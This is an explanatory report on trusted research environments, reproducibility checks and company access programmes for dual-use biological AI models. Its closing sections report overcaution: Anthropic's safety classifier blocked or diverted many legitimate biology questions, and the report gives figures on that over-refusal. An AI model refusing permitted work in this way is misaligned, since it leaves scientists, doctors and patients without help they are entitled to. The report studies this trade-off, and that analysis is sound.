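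People who fill in records by hand can forget things or leave them out on purpose. *Semi-automated data provenance tracking for transparent data production and linkage*, by O'Sullivan, Markovic and colleagues, presents a prototype that tracks the origin of data as staff link datasets inside a TRE, so that others can audit the work. Similarly, in the Eastern England SDE, prepared data can reach researchers only through a program whose exact version the system has stored.

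Automatic records also let an overseer check a developer's model card, which she would otherwise have to take on trust. If the card lists one dataset but the log shows that the training job opened two, she can ask the developer why.

### VISTA, from questionnaire to register

The most complete working example comes from a project to bring AI safely into the Eastern England SDE. DARE UK's *VISTA* describes the project, which Cambridge University Hospitals led for 14 months with £393,725 of funding. Its products include the *VISTA AI Risk Assessment Toolkit*, which covers a model from the first application to its release.

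Suppose a cardiologist wants to train a model on data from patients with heart failure, one of the diseases in the project's test cases. She begins with the Researcher AI Questionnaire, which reviewers use with an AI Risk Assessment Form to understand how she will build the model, what data she will use and what safeguards her project needs. While developing the model, she can use SACRO-ML, software that simulates privacy attacks, to find risky settings.

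When a researcher wants to take a model out of the environment, she follows a procedure that Eastern England SDE (2026) published in March. She documents the model's purpose and training, and gives the checkers the files they need. They can release the model, send it back for changes or refuse to release it. A register then records each approved model.

These documents are most useful together. Before the finished model leaves the TRE, a checker can compare it with what the cardiologist proposed months earlier. If somebody later invented a better attack, the register would also help TRE staff identify which released models might be vulnerable and whom to warn.

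Clarke, in a companion report on the project, concludes that such checks can fit into real research without disrupting the analysis, though researchers need clearer guidance and better introductory material. DARE UK says the project exported outputs from AI models safely and made previously unfeasible studies possible. Neither Clarke nor DARE UK reports how many models the checkers refused or how many mistakes they made, so their accounts are evidence that the process is workable but don't show whether it catches bad models.

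The SDE gave itself full marks on 88% of SATRE's mandatory requirements in its first self-assessment, according to DARE UK's *VISTA accelerating the safe use of AI in health data research*. In the July 2026 version, it still gives itself only partial marks for verifying users' identities and for handling outputs that nobody can check by hand, such as trained models. It also doesn't regularly report to managers on how well its governance works. All three gaps would matter more in a TRE for dangerous models.

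The toolkit is designed to protect patients' privacy, so a university would have to add to it before using it for a virus model. The questionnaire should cover what the model might be able to do that public models cannot, and who will be able to retrain it. A biosecurity specialist should help fill in the risk form. The university would also have to reconsider risks that a health-data TRE has good reason to accept. For example, Eastern England SDE tolerates screenshots because the data are anonymised before anyone sees them, so a screenshot reveals little about any patient. But a screenshot of a protein design may reveal the whole design.

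One existing privacy control would work for dual-use models with little change. UK LLC regularly audits projects and outputs to check that researchers use AI models only for their approved purpose, because a general model can predict many outcomes they have no approval to study. An auditor with the right training could also check whether a vaccine project had drifted towards making a virus more dangerous.

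### Oxford's checklist for open models

Most university researchers who use AI models download them and run them on whatever computer they have, without ever using a TRE. The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* describes ordinary good practice for doing this.

Under the checklist, researchers should confirm that a credible organisation published the model, read the full model card, and find out which earlier model and data the model came from. Files in some formats can run hidden code when opened, so researchers should scan them and first try the model on an isolated machine without sensitive data. If the model goes into use, they should log its interactions where the model cannot reach or alter them.

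The approval process for a model should pause unless its origin and training data can be traced, it has behaved acceptably in realistic tests, including deliberate attacks, and its named owner, version and review date are on record. Taken literally, the training data requirement would rule out many popular models, because their developers don't publish what they used.

Oxford's guidance mainly protects the university from bad models and does much less to protect other people from misuse by researchers. It does call for a model inventory, which records each approved model's owner, version, purpose and risk rating. A biosecurity officer could use the inventory to see which groups run powerful biological models and offer them help or a place in a TRE. The inventory would not show who had downloaded a model without telling the university, which is easy to do with a public model.

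### What the public should see

Overseers need detailed records to decide whether a particular model is safe to use, while the public needs to know what kind of work goes on, who is responsible for it and whether the rules are working. Health-data TREs already do a good job of informing the public. Eastern England SDE says in *Eastern England Secure Data Environment* that it publishes a summary of every approved project, and OpenSAFELY goes further with a public log of every job that researchers run on real data.

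A TRE for dangerous models could not copy all of this, because a detailed model card may itself be hazardous. Stating that a model learned from unpublished measurements of animal viruses is usually harmless. But if the card lists which measurements improved the model's most dangerous ability, and by how much, an attacker can learn what data to look for. Attackers can already learn some of this from the published results on Evo 2, which show which missing data to add back. A public register can also help thieves if it names the few laboratories whose weights are worth stealing.

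For a virus model, a sensible division might look like this:

| Record | What overseers see | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | All test results, including those on dangerous abilities | The purpose, barred uses and a contact |
| Datasheet | Exact viruses, measurements and methods | The general kind of data and its Biosecurity Data Level |
| Register | The owner, version, location of the weights and list of users | The number of models at each level and a plain summary of the research |
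| Audit log | Every entry | Yearly totals of sessions, alarms and confirmed breaches |

The TRE's biosecurity reviewers should read the full model card and decide which details to withhold from the public version, because a developer may be tempted to call an embarrassing test result hazardous. The public card should say that a fuller one exists and who can apply to read it. Otherwise a researcher at Oxford, whose checklist treats a vague model card as a warning sign, could not tell whether details were withheld responsibly or left out through carelessness.

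### When someone breaks the agreement

The logs and documents are backed by a contract, whose force depends on what happens to people who break it. In *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications*, Clayton, Rose and colleagues (2025) question whether anyone can enforce the limits in data use agreements, and who would do so. Repositories often lack the staff and legal tools to monitor users, and temporarily suspending someone's access is unlikely to deter misuse. Neither of the two main sets of US federal rules that protect patients and research participants gives people harmed by a privacy breach the right to sue.

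The best-documented recent case involves UK Biobank, which holds health data on about 500,000 volunteers. On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace (UK Biobank, 2026). Staff found more than 160 listings that seemed relevant. Most offered analysis services or public statistics, but three appeared to offer participants' records without names, and one of those covered all 500,000 people.

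UK Biobank had moved most research onto a cloud platform in 2024 and blocked downloads of its data files. Researchers could still download their own results, and nobody checked whether these contained participants' records. UK Biobank believes that the people involved altered the data and took it out this way. In two of the three cases, a hospital reported that someone not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account.

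Logs played little part in uncovering or investigating the breach. The anonymous researcher revealed it, and analysts then traced the data to particular projects by comparing samples and screenshots with UK Biobank's records of what it had supplied. The hospitals identified two of the individuals. By the time of the June report, the company that runs the platform had handed over logs going back to mid-2024, but UK Biobank had only begun to review them and warned that they might be incomplete.

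An independent expert who examined the case noted that UK Biobank might never have learned of the sales without the email. Its existing controls for detecting its data in public places had not flagged these listings. A second anonymous email, on 25 April, reported a company that might be misusing the data for training courses. Both tips seem to have come from researchers. TREs should therefore give users an easy and safe way to report misuse, which costs far less than anomaly detection.

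UK Biobank's sanctions were severe by the standards Clayton and colleagues describe. It banned the hospitals it linked to the listings and told the research teams to delete their data. Alibaba, which owns Xianyu, removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. The UK's data protection regulator began a separate inquiry into whether a third party had committed an offence. UK Biobank relied heavily on the hospitals' own accounts of what had happened and had little opportunity to verify them.

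On 23 April, nine days after the first email, UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone, including honest researchers, and stopped all running analyses. It told 28,582 researchers by email. In June it said the platform would stay closed until it had a system for checking outputs, probably manual at first, with an automated one due in early 2027. Checking outputs from the start would have slowed research a little, but the sudden closure halted it for weeks and put some students' thesis deadlines at risk.

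### What privacy breaches leave unknown

This case can't show the rate of misuse. UK Biobank has thousands of project workspaces and found three suspicious offers of participants' data, but it found them because the sellers advertised, so the count omits anyone who exported data and kept quiet. Published figures from other TREs would help. SATRE requires TREs to log incidents internally but only recommends that they publish incidents and near misses. Eastern England SDE rates itself as partly meeting that recommendation.

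Even a complete count of privacy breaches would be little help in estimating how often people misuse models. The sellers on Xianyu apparently wanted customers, whereas somebody planning to cause mass harm has strong reasons to stay silent. How often students sell health records is also no guide to how many people with access to a virus model would want to use it as a weapon. That number may be zero at most universities, and a TRE could run for decades without its operators learning whether its safeguards work.

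Leaks would also be harder to investigate. UK Biobank could recognise its own data because it had the originals. Because a new protein design has no original, investigators could link it to a TRE only if the log had kept the model's outputs or the design carried a hidden mark that survived editing. They would have nothing to compare if a researcher left with only an idea in her head.

A dangerous design could leak the same way the UK Biobank data did, through a borrowed account and an unchecked results file. The bans and deleted listings used in that case would not work for a design, because they limit the damage only while few people have a copy and the copies can still be found.

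## Checking results that outsiders cannot freely rerun

Scientists expect to check each other's results, but a TRE withholds the data or the model that an outside checker would need. Suppose a university team reports that a virus model in its TRE can predict which mutations help a virus escape a vaccine. Vaccine developers would want to verify this before relying on it. The team could publish the weights so that anyone could try the model, but that would defeat the purpose of the TRE.

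A sceptical virologist could check the claim in several ways. If the team publishes its code, she can read it and may spot a mistake in the method, but she can't tell whether that code produced the published figures. To find out, someone can run a reproducibility check, which means rerunning the code on the same data and model to see whether it gives the reported result. This check can miss errors in the data, because it reuses them. She could also repeat the study with new viruses or another model, which scientists usually call replication. This tests whether the finding holds more widely, but if the replication fails, she can't be sure whether the first team was wrong or her material was different.

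Reading the code is the easiest of these checks for a TRE to allow, but it is a poor substitute for a rerun. *The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility* (Pérignon) describes a project in which 168 research teams answered the same six questions about 720 million financial transactions. When checkers reran the teams' code on the same data, they got exactly the same results only 52% of the time. Often the code doesn't run at all. *OpenSAFELY* (Nab, Schaffer and colleagues, 2024) cites a test of code that researchers deposited in a Harvard archive. Of the files written in R, a statistics language, 74% stopped with an error, and 56% still did after the testers fixed common problems.

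### How OpenSAFELY works

OpenSAFELY, one of the TREs that Bloomfield and colleagues cite as an example for pathogen data, covers the family doctors' records of more than 99% of people in England. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford built it during the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers use it without seeing any patient's record.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a blood-pressure drug reduces strokes. She first writes a short program that defines which patients she needs and what data about them. The program uses codelists, which are lists of the codes doctors enter for a condition or a medicine. OpenSAFELY then generates dummy data, random made-up records with the same structure as the real ones. She writes her analysis on her own computer and tests it on the dummy data until it runs without errors.

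She uploads the code to GitHub, a website for sharing programs, with a file that lists every step, its order and the software it needs. When she submits a job, OpenSAFELY runs the code on the real records in the data centres of the companies that supply doctors' software. She can then view the resulting tables and graphs inside the secure environment (Bennett Institute, 2025). If she wants to use any of them in a paper, at least two trained people check them first. Most checks take less than half an hour, and most requests come back within seven days, according to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025).

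A public website, OpenSAFELY Jobs, logs every job that uses real patient data. Researchers may keep their code private while they are still working, but they must publish it when they share their results, and no later than 12 months after first running it on real records. Nab and colleagues found public code for all 59 papers completed on the platform by January 2024. In medical research generally, researchers share code for fewer than 0.5% of papers. The rate is much higher for OpenSAFELY because sharing code is a condition of using it.

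Anyone can download her code and run it on dummy data with the same software she used. This shows that the code works and lets a critic examine every choice she made, but it doesn't reproduce her results, because the dummy records are random. Another approved researcher could run the code on the real records, but the numbers might still differ slightly, because one of the two main databases is rebuilt every week as patients change doctors and doctors correct old entries. Results are easier to reproduce in a TRE that holds a model, because the weights stay the same until someone retrains the model.

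By spring 2026, the OpenSAFELY platform had over 200 projects from 30 organisations (OpenSAFELY, 2026). The Bennett Institute announced in February that the platform would accept studies on subjects other than COVID-19 (*OpenSAFELY news*, 2026).

A TRE could use the same method for a dual-use model. Researchers would write their code against a harmless stand-in that accepts the same inputs, and the TRE would run it on the real model. OpenMined's enclave trial with GPT-2 worked in much this way. Researchers would never have direct access to the weights, which would make theft much harder but would also make the model harder to explore. Nab and colleagues acknowledge that working without the real data can make problems slower to solve, and a biologist who wants to know why a model fails on one virus would learn little from a stand-in that fails differently.

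The rule that all code becomes public would need an exception, because code for finding mutations that make a virus more dangerous may itself be hazardous. The TRE's biosecurity reviewers should read all the code and publish only what is safe.

### Sending a checker inside

Where the public can't rerun a study, a trusted outsider may be able to. In France, the non-profit cascad (Certification Agency for Scientific Code and Data), which Pérignon and a colleague founded in 2019, reruns studies that use confidential records. Cascad works with CASD, a public centre that gives researchers secure access to data from the French statistics office, the central bank and government ministries.

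A researcher who wants a certificate sends cascad her paper, her code and a file that explains which data and software she used. According to CASD's *Reproducibility Certification*, CASD then sets up a temporary virtual machine with the confidential data and the code, and opens it to a cascad reviewer whom the French committee on statistical secrecy has accredited. The reviewer runs the code and compares the results with the tables and figures in the paper. If they match, the researcher gets a certificate that she can show to a journal. The process takes 15 to 30 days. Cascad charges €500, and CASD adds €2,000 for its machine after the first certification on a project.

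CASD reports more than 30 certifications since the pilot, but that number is not enough to calculate a pass rate. Cascad has also carried out about 80 checks for economics journals. Pérignon writes that the most time-consuming task, apart from getting access to restricted data, is rebuilding the software the authors used. Checkers also struggle to find the results because many programs print numbers to a long log instead of producing the paper's tables.

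The American Economic Association (AEA), which publishes several leading economics journals, runs checks on a larger scale. Its data editor, Lars Vilhuber, set up a lab that handles about 400 articles a year. The AEA Data Editor's *Impacts of AEA Data Editing* counts about 2,791 manuscripts and 4,470 reports since 2019. Undergraduates do almost all the checking after about 20 hours of training, and most papers need no more than two rounds. The work depends on funding from the association, which is likely to cut the budget.

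Vilhuber (2026) reports in *TRACE* that 62% of the 384 papers his team assessed for the journal in 2025 used data with access restrictions. The team got private access to the data for 45% of those, or about 107 papers, and checked them. It did not obtain the restricted data for the other 131 or so, a third of all the papers assessed.

Studies without such access miss all of this work. Vilhuber cites a large project in which more than 3,500 researchers tested 110 recent articles and could reproduce 85% of them. None of the articles used restricted data, so the figure may not hold for research in TREs. Errors could be more common in research with restricted data because fewer people look for them, or less common if TREs impose better habits.

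Everyone who checks a dangerous model could also misuse it. A university should not give a virus model to a rotating group of undergraduates, even though this works well in economics. CASD's arrangement is a better fit because the reviewer is accredited, works in an environment separate from the researcher's and loses access when the check is over. The reviewer also only needs to run the model, not retrain or copy it.

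The French experience suggests that universities would benefit from sharing such checkers. Pérignon cites 134 articles based on CASD data in 91 journals, and each journal would have needed its own lengthy accreditation to check its articles. He also cites an estimate that 12 economics journals could cut the average cost of a check from $763 to $330 by sharing one team. A check on an AI model may cost far more than either sum because of the computing.

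### Certifying the first run

The TRACE (Transparency Certified) project aims to make many reruns unnecessary by having the TRE document the original run well enough for a reader to trust it.

Before the run, the system lists every file and its hash. It then runs the code and records the software, the timing and whether the program was isolated. Afterwards it makes a second list, which includes the results. Staff remove the confidential files and record the removal. The organisation then signs the record with a cryptographic key, and the researcher takes away the code, the results and the signed record. If she later changes a number in a table, the file will no longer match the hash in the record.

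The project also aims to make existing certificates more informative. Vilhuber points out that a reader of an ordinary certificate often can't tell whether the authors helped the checker, whether the program could reach the internet or whether the checker changed the code. *TROV* (Li, McPhillips and colleagues, 2025) defines a standard vocabulary for such details, so that software can compare certificates from different organisations.

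Vilhuber lists the limits of a signed record. It can confirm that the code created files that were not there before, but not that the analysis is correct or that the researcher handed over everything. The organisation affirms only that it followed its own process. A reader therefore still has to trust the TRE, though attestation from an enclave could reduce how much.

Repeating an AI training run that took hundreds of processors several weeks would cost as much as the original, and few universities would pay for it. With a signed record of the first run, a checker could rerun only the tests of the finished model, which are much cheaper.

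TRACE is at an early stage. Its developers have built a working system called SIVACOR, which Vilhuber estimates could handle 20–40% of the papers submitted to the AEA. He also reports that the World Bank and partners at central banks are adding the method to their own systems.

### Packaging the approvals with the results

Readers of a TRE study may also want to know who approved it. Five Safes RO-Crate is a standard way to package that information with the research. RO-Crate's *Five Safes Crate* describes a package that begins as a request, with project details and a reference to an analysis the TRE has already approved. The TRE validates the request, signs it off, runs the analysis and checks the output for private information. It records each step in the package, so the results include a history of the decisions behind them.

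The standard matters because TREs currently describe their data and research inconsistently, which DARE UK's *Five Safes RO-Crate* says makes studies harder to reproduce. A TRE for dual-use models could add a biosecurity review as another recorded step. Outside readers could then see, without seeing the model, that a reviewer had approved the analysis, but they could not tell from the package whether the reviewer had done the job well.

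### What has to stay the same in an AI study

A study that uses an AI model has more parts that can change than one that uses a table of exam results. For others to be able to check its researchers' work, a TRE has to keep a copy or record of each of these parts.

| What to keep | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the weights | A retrained model gives different answers under the same name |
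| The software image | A newer library calculates something differently |
| The data and the exact prompts | A small change in wording changes the answer |
| The random seed and the settings for randomness | The model makes different random choices |
| The type and number of processors | Small rounding differences lead to a different answer |

Many models that generate text or proteins choose each piece partly at random. A number called the random seed starts the sequence of random choices, so the same seed should produce the same output, but in practice it may not. Processors round numbers after each calculation, so a sum can depend slightly on the order in which the numbers are added, and that order can vary between machines. If two amino acids are almost equally likely, this small difference can change which one the model chooses.

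Small differences add up over a long output. Suppose a model generates a protein of 300 amino acids, and rounding has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing each one. The chance that the whole protein comes out the same is 0.999^300, or about 74%. About one protein in four would differ somewhere, even if nobody made a mistake.

The checker should therefore compare overall results and decide before the rerun how large a difference to accept. Suppose the team reported that 40 of 200 designs (20%) passed a computer test, and 46 (23%) passed in a rerun with a new seed. Chance alone typically produces a gap of about four percentage points between two such samples, so the rerun supports the original result. If 80 designs (40%) had passed in the rerun, chance alone would almost certainly not explain the difference.

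### When a hosted model changes or disappears

Researchers with only hosted access depend on the provider to keep the same model version running, and providers often don't. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers on language technology published since 2018. Of the 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6% relied on at least one version that the provider had since withdrawn or marked for withdrawal. About a third used at least one that had already been shut down, and in 1,348 papers every such model had been shut down. Only 14% of model mentions gave the exact version, so it is often unclear which version a researcher would need to rerun.

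Medical research has the same problem. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,931 mentions of language models in the abstracts of medical papers. In 42% of them, the provider had retired the model before publication or was due to retire it within two years. Journals can take so long that a paper is out of date when it appears. A third of the papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after Anthropic had retired it. These figures are for general language models. Many biological models, by contrast, are free to download, and anyone who saved a copy can still run it.

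A provider can also change a model without withdrawing it. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) reports that the accuracy of one hosted OpenAI model shifted sharply within a day in November 2024, after the company changed what it served at that model's address. A researcher who reran her study the next day could have concluded that her first result was wrong.

Saving a model's raw outputs limits how much of an analysis becomes unrepeatable when the model is withdrawn. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a study that tested hosted models in May and June 2026. By mid-August, ten of the fifteen models it had originally named were no longer available. Most of the analysis could still be repeated because the researchers had kept 293 raw outputs as well as summary tables. For a dangerous model, the raw outputs should stay in the trusted research environment with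 the weights.

The best solution is for providers to keep old versions of their models available. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) proposes that providers let users choose an exact version, keep it running for a reasonable period and give assurances that it has not changed. Until they do, researchers can at least follow the advice in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) to report the version, date and settings, and to run the same test on an open model that others can download. The open-model test will not work when no open model has the ability under study, which will often be the case for the most dangerous abilities.

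A TRE that holds the weights avoids the problem because it can keep old versions indefinitely. But each archived version is one more file to protect, and it may lack safeguards that the developer added later. The TRE should store old versions encrypted and offline, and load one only when a checker needs it.

### Claude Science and its record of each figure

Software can now automatically record much of what a rerun requires. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Science, a desktop program in which its AI model Claude writes and runs analyses for a researcher. With each figure, the program saves the exact code, the software environment, a plain description of the method and the whole conversation that produced the figure, according to Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026). A colleague who doubts a figure months later can open this record and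 rerun the code.

The saved code also keeps the result reproducible when Claude changes. If Claude writes a program that counts mutations, the program will give the same count after Anthropic retires that version of Claude. But if the program itself calls a hosted model, that part of the analysis can't be rerun once the model is retired.

A second AI agent, the reviewer, looks for wrong citations, numbers with no clear origin and figures that don't match their code. The program's documentation, Anthropic's *Claude Science*, warns that the reviewer compares claims with the record of what ran and does not rerun the analysis. It might notice that a paper reports 46 designs where the record shows 40, but it could miss an error in the data behind the 40. Anthropic's announcement quotes an early user, the epidemiologist Stephen Francis, whose group independently validated the program's results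 and found them sound. This is encouraging, but it is one group's experience, as presented by the company.

A sealed TRE has no internet connection, so it could not use Claude Science as it stands. The data and code stay on the researcher's computer, but the program sends Claude the context needed for each step. A university would need a version of the model that runs inside the TRE. The conversation record would then also be useful to overseers, because it shows what a researcher asked for as well as what her code did.

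Tools like this will also increase the number of results that need checking. Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues argue in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) that verifying discoveries is now harder than producing them. A laboratory that checks 400 papers a year by hand could not keep up with AI agents that produce thousands of analyses, so automatic records such as TRACE's will matter more as the agents improve.

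### Can reproducibility checks catch misuse?

A successful rerun shows that the declared code produced the declared result, but not why the researcher wanted it. For example, a search for mutations that help a virus escape immunity will reproduce equally well whether the researcher plans to update a vaccine or design a virus that evades one.

A researcher may also have done things she never declared. Suppose she ran 60 jobs on a virus model, and the code for her paper accounts for 12. The other 48 are probably failed attempts and ideas that led nowhere, but one could be a search for a more dangerous variant. A checker who reruns the 12 will find nothing wrong. OpenSAFELY would do better because it logs all 60 and offers no other way to run code on the real data. The complete log would protect against undeclared work even if nobody ever reran the study.

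Another weakness is that checkers usually see a study when it is close to publication, which may be a year after the work was done. Someone who plans to cause mass harm has no reason to submit a paper, so checkers may never see their work.

Comparing results with the code that supposedly produced them could, however, catch some smuggling. In the UK Biobank breach, the people involved seem to have altered participants' data and taken them out as if they were results. If staff had rerun the declared code, its output would not have matched the altered files. A thief could avoid this by putting the alteration in the code, but then a reviewer might see it. Rerunning everything would double the computing, so a TRE could rerun only the code behind large files and a random sample of the rest. A signed record of the first run would take less computing, and would also work for models whose output varies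 from run to run.

Reproducibility can make misuse easier. An honest checker needs the full set of code, prompts, settings and seeds, but anyone who obtained the weights could use the same material to recreate a dangerous result without understanding how it works. For the most hazardous studies, this material should go to an accredited checker and stay out of the public version of the paper.

Certificates may therefore do more to prevent accidental release than deliberate misuse. Journals' demands for open data and code push academics to publish material that would be safer in a TRE. If a journal accepted a certificate from an accredited checker instead, the team with the virus model could publish its finding and keep the weights in the TRE. Vilhuber expects journals to examine an organisation's process before accepting its first certificate, then rely on that process for later papers. For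 a virology TRE, a journal would also need to ask how the TRE chooses its checkers, because a careless choice could give the wrong person access to the model.

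## Company access programmes for university scientists

The companies that own the strongest general AI models don't give universities the weights, so a university can't run one in its own TRE. In 2026, a biologist who wanted such a model for dual-use work generally needed a vetted account from OpenAI or Anthropic, which gave her hosted access under the company's rules.

Both companies restrict what the general public can ask about biology, so an ordinary account was not enough. Anthropic was already making exceptions in May 2025. Its staff manually checked whether a user's organisation was legitimate, followed company policy and kept information secure, and exempted approved users from the biology filters. In 2026 both companies expanded this kind of vetting into named programmes.

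### How a company account differs from a university TRE

Suppose a virologist wants help understanding why a vaccine protects poorly against a new variant. In a university TRE, she would work in a sealed space and wait for output checkers to release her results. With a company account, she would enter her questions and any necessary unpublished data into a service on the company's machines and get an answer within minutes, unless software blocked it.

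| | University TRE | Company programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves users | TRE staff and the data's owner | Company staff; Anthropic developed its programme with the US government |
| Who holds the logs | The TRE | Usually the company |
| Who sets the rules | The TRE and the data's owner | The company, which can change them for all users at once |
| Who checks results | People, before a file leaves | Mostly software, while the model is answering |
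| Who hears appeals | Varies; Bloomfield and colleagues propose an independent body | The company, if anyone |

A company can compare requests from all its customers, so it might notice that accounts at three universities are each being used to request part of the same dangerous design. Monitoring within a single university's TRE would reveal only one part.

But the company may not keep the evidence for long. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, users of its least restricted models must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. UK Biobank's investigators, by contrast, received logs going back almost two years. If an inquiry into an AI account began two months after a suspicious request, the conversation might be gone unless monitoring had already flagged it.

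Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes another arrangement the company is introducing, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores the conversations in its own cloud space, Anthropic's software monitors them for misuse, and by default the customer does any human review. A university that used it would hold its own logs, as it does in a trusted research environment. Its reviewers would understand the research better than Anthropic's staff would, but they would be investigating their colleagues.

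Scientists have little recourse when a company rejects their applications. OpenAI says in *Rosalind Biodefense Program* that it receives too many biodefense proposals to give detailed feedback on rejected ones, though applicants may revise and resubmit them. All decisions are "final and binding" in Anthropic's AI for Science, a programme of free credits that includes a biosecurity assessment of each application. A rejected virologist may not know what to fix, because she may never learn whether the company doubted her project, her university's security or her identity.

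Anthropic also does its own biology research. *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a laboratory near San Francisco where the company plans to have its models control robots. Anthropic told Reuters that it isn't competing with drug and biotech companies. There is a potential conflict of interest, because scientists who have to describe unpublished projects to get access are describing them to another research organisation.

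### OpenAI's special access programme and GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes access for select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and their intended uses of the models. Approved users get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weapons or other acute risks and monitors accounts for abuse. Institutions request the application form from their OpenAI account representative, which is easier for a large university with a contract than for a small laboratory without one.

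In April 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model specialised in biology, drug discovery and medicine. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a test for which Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied unpublished RNA sequences and 57 past scores by human experts. GPT-Rosalind ranked above the 95th percentile of the experts at predicting what a sequence does, and around the 84th at writing new sequences. These figures are for the best of ten attempts, so a typical attempt would have ranked lower.

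At first only business customers in the United States could apply. OpenAI asked them to meet three conditions:

- They do legitimate scientific research with a clear public benefit.
- They have governance, compliance and controls against misuse.
- They restrict the model to approved users in a secure, well-managed environment.

These conditions largely match safe projects, safe people and safe settings in the Five Safes. A university that already runs a TRE could use its vetting procedures and security audits as evidence that it meets the conditions. None corresponds to safe outputs, so the applicant doesn't have to show that anyone will check what its researchers do with the model's answers.

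OpenAI has since widened access to GPT-Rosalind. IT Brief Australia reported that when OpenAI updated the model in June, qualified organisations without an Enterprise account could use a workspace managed by OpenAI. On 11 September the model became available to eligible organisations worldwide.

### Rosalind Biodefense and the Academic Plan

On 29 May 2026 OpenAI announced free use of GPT-Rosalind for teams that build defences against disease. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* invites applications from universities, charities, companies and government-affiliated groups worldwide. Applicants can work on subjects such as modelling epidemics, detecting outbreaks early, screening and developing medical countermeasures. The application form has sections on responsible use, biosecurity, and security and access controls.

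The first partners included Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and CEPI, a vaccine funder that is planning its own AI platform. The Johns Hopkins laboratory intends to use GPT-Rosalind in a system for screening mutant enzymes, to develop treatments and to characterise new biological threats. Someone with harmful aims could use similar methods, so OpenAI relies heavily on vetting the institution.

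OpenAI also expects the projects it sponsors to share their results widely, and gives priority to applicants with a clear plan for doing so. That makes sense for an outbreak model, but if a project studies how a pathogen might change, the university should have its own biosecurity reviewers read the results before researchers share them.

On 15 October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced the Rosalind Academic Plan for academic laboratories. OpenAI sponsors the access, and one scientist applies on behalf of the whole laboratory. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the plan is for laboratories at US universities. A virologist in Leeds would have to propose a biodefense project or have her university apply under a business agreement, because an individual subscription does not include the model.

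### Anthropic's two versions of one model

Anthropic also restricts the biological abilities of a powerful model, but it releases the same model under two names. Claude Fable is available to everyone and has strict safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos has looser safeguards and is only for vetted users. HLTH (2026) reported that when version 5 launched in June 2026, the vetted users were selected biology researchers and the participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cybersecurity initiative.

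When someone asks Fable a question, a smaller AI system called a safety classifier checks whether the question falls in a restricted area. If it does, the system passes the question to a less capable model from Anthropic's Opus series. Anthropic calls this a fallback. In many cases, Opus still answers the question.

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked in this way. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why. The company's tests had found that the model could outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks and give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Harmless and harmful requests can also look alike. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed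 the model for everybody by weeks or months, so Anthropic released it with a crude one and accepted that it would block many legitimate questions.

This was a reasonable choice for most of Anthropic's customers, because programmers and lawyers rarely ask about viruses. It mainly disadvantaged biologists, doctors and patients.

### What the 85% cut covered

On 6 August Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. In its own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. People can now ask Fable to interpret a laboratory result, explain symptoms or teach them biology, and health workers can get more help with clinical tasks.

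Fable still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. Even with an 85% cut in fallbacks, virologists, who most needed the model, might have noticed no improvement. For example, if 1,000 questions a day had caused fallbacks before the change, 900 from patients, students and doctors and 100 from virologists, the cut would leave 150, which could include all 100 from virologists.

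When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 a month later, it described the figure more narrowly, saying that the safeguards fired 85% less often on benign questions about elementary biology and medicine. Neither version shows how often the classifier wrongly blocks working scientists, which is the number a university would need.

Falling back to Opus 5 also became a greater disadvantage as Fable improved. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test in which AI agents carry out research tasks, Anthropic measured 24.7% for Fable 5 and 29.0% for Opus 5, a difference that could be due to chance. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%. The test covers more than biology, and Fable's safeguards were on, so Opus 5 may have done some of Fable's biology tasks. Still, a scientist sent to Opus 5 probably lost little on such work in July but could have been losing a lot by September.

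### The verification programme for life scientists

At the September launch, Anthropic also announced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted professionals a version of Mythos with safeguards designed for research and development and leaves all its other safeguards in place. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants, but did not say how many. At the time, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations.

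One test of Mythos 5.1 shows why a biologist would want it. Anthropic used the model to design proteins that bind to 12 targets, and outside laboratories made and tested them. Nearly 50% of the designs worked, compared with the 10–15% typical in the field.

By December the current version was Mythos 5.2. Life scientists at vetted organisations can apply for access through the verification programme, which also covers Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. In its description of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic no longer mentions a limit to US organisations, but it doesn't promise to admit foreign ones either.

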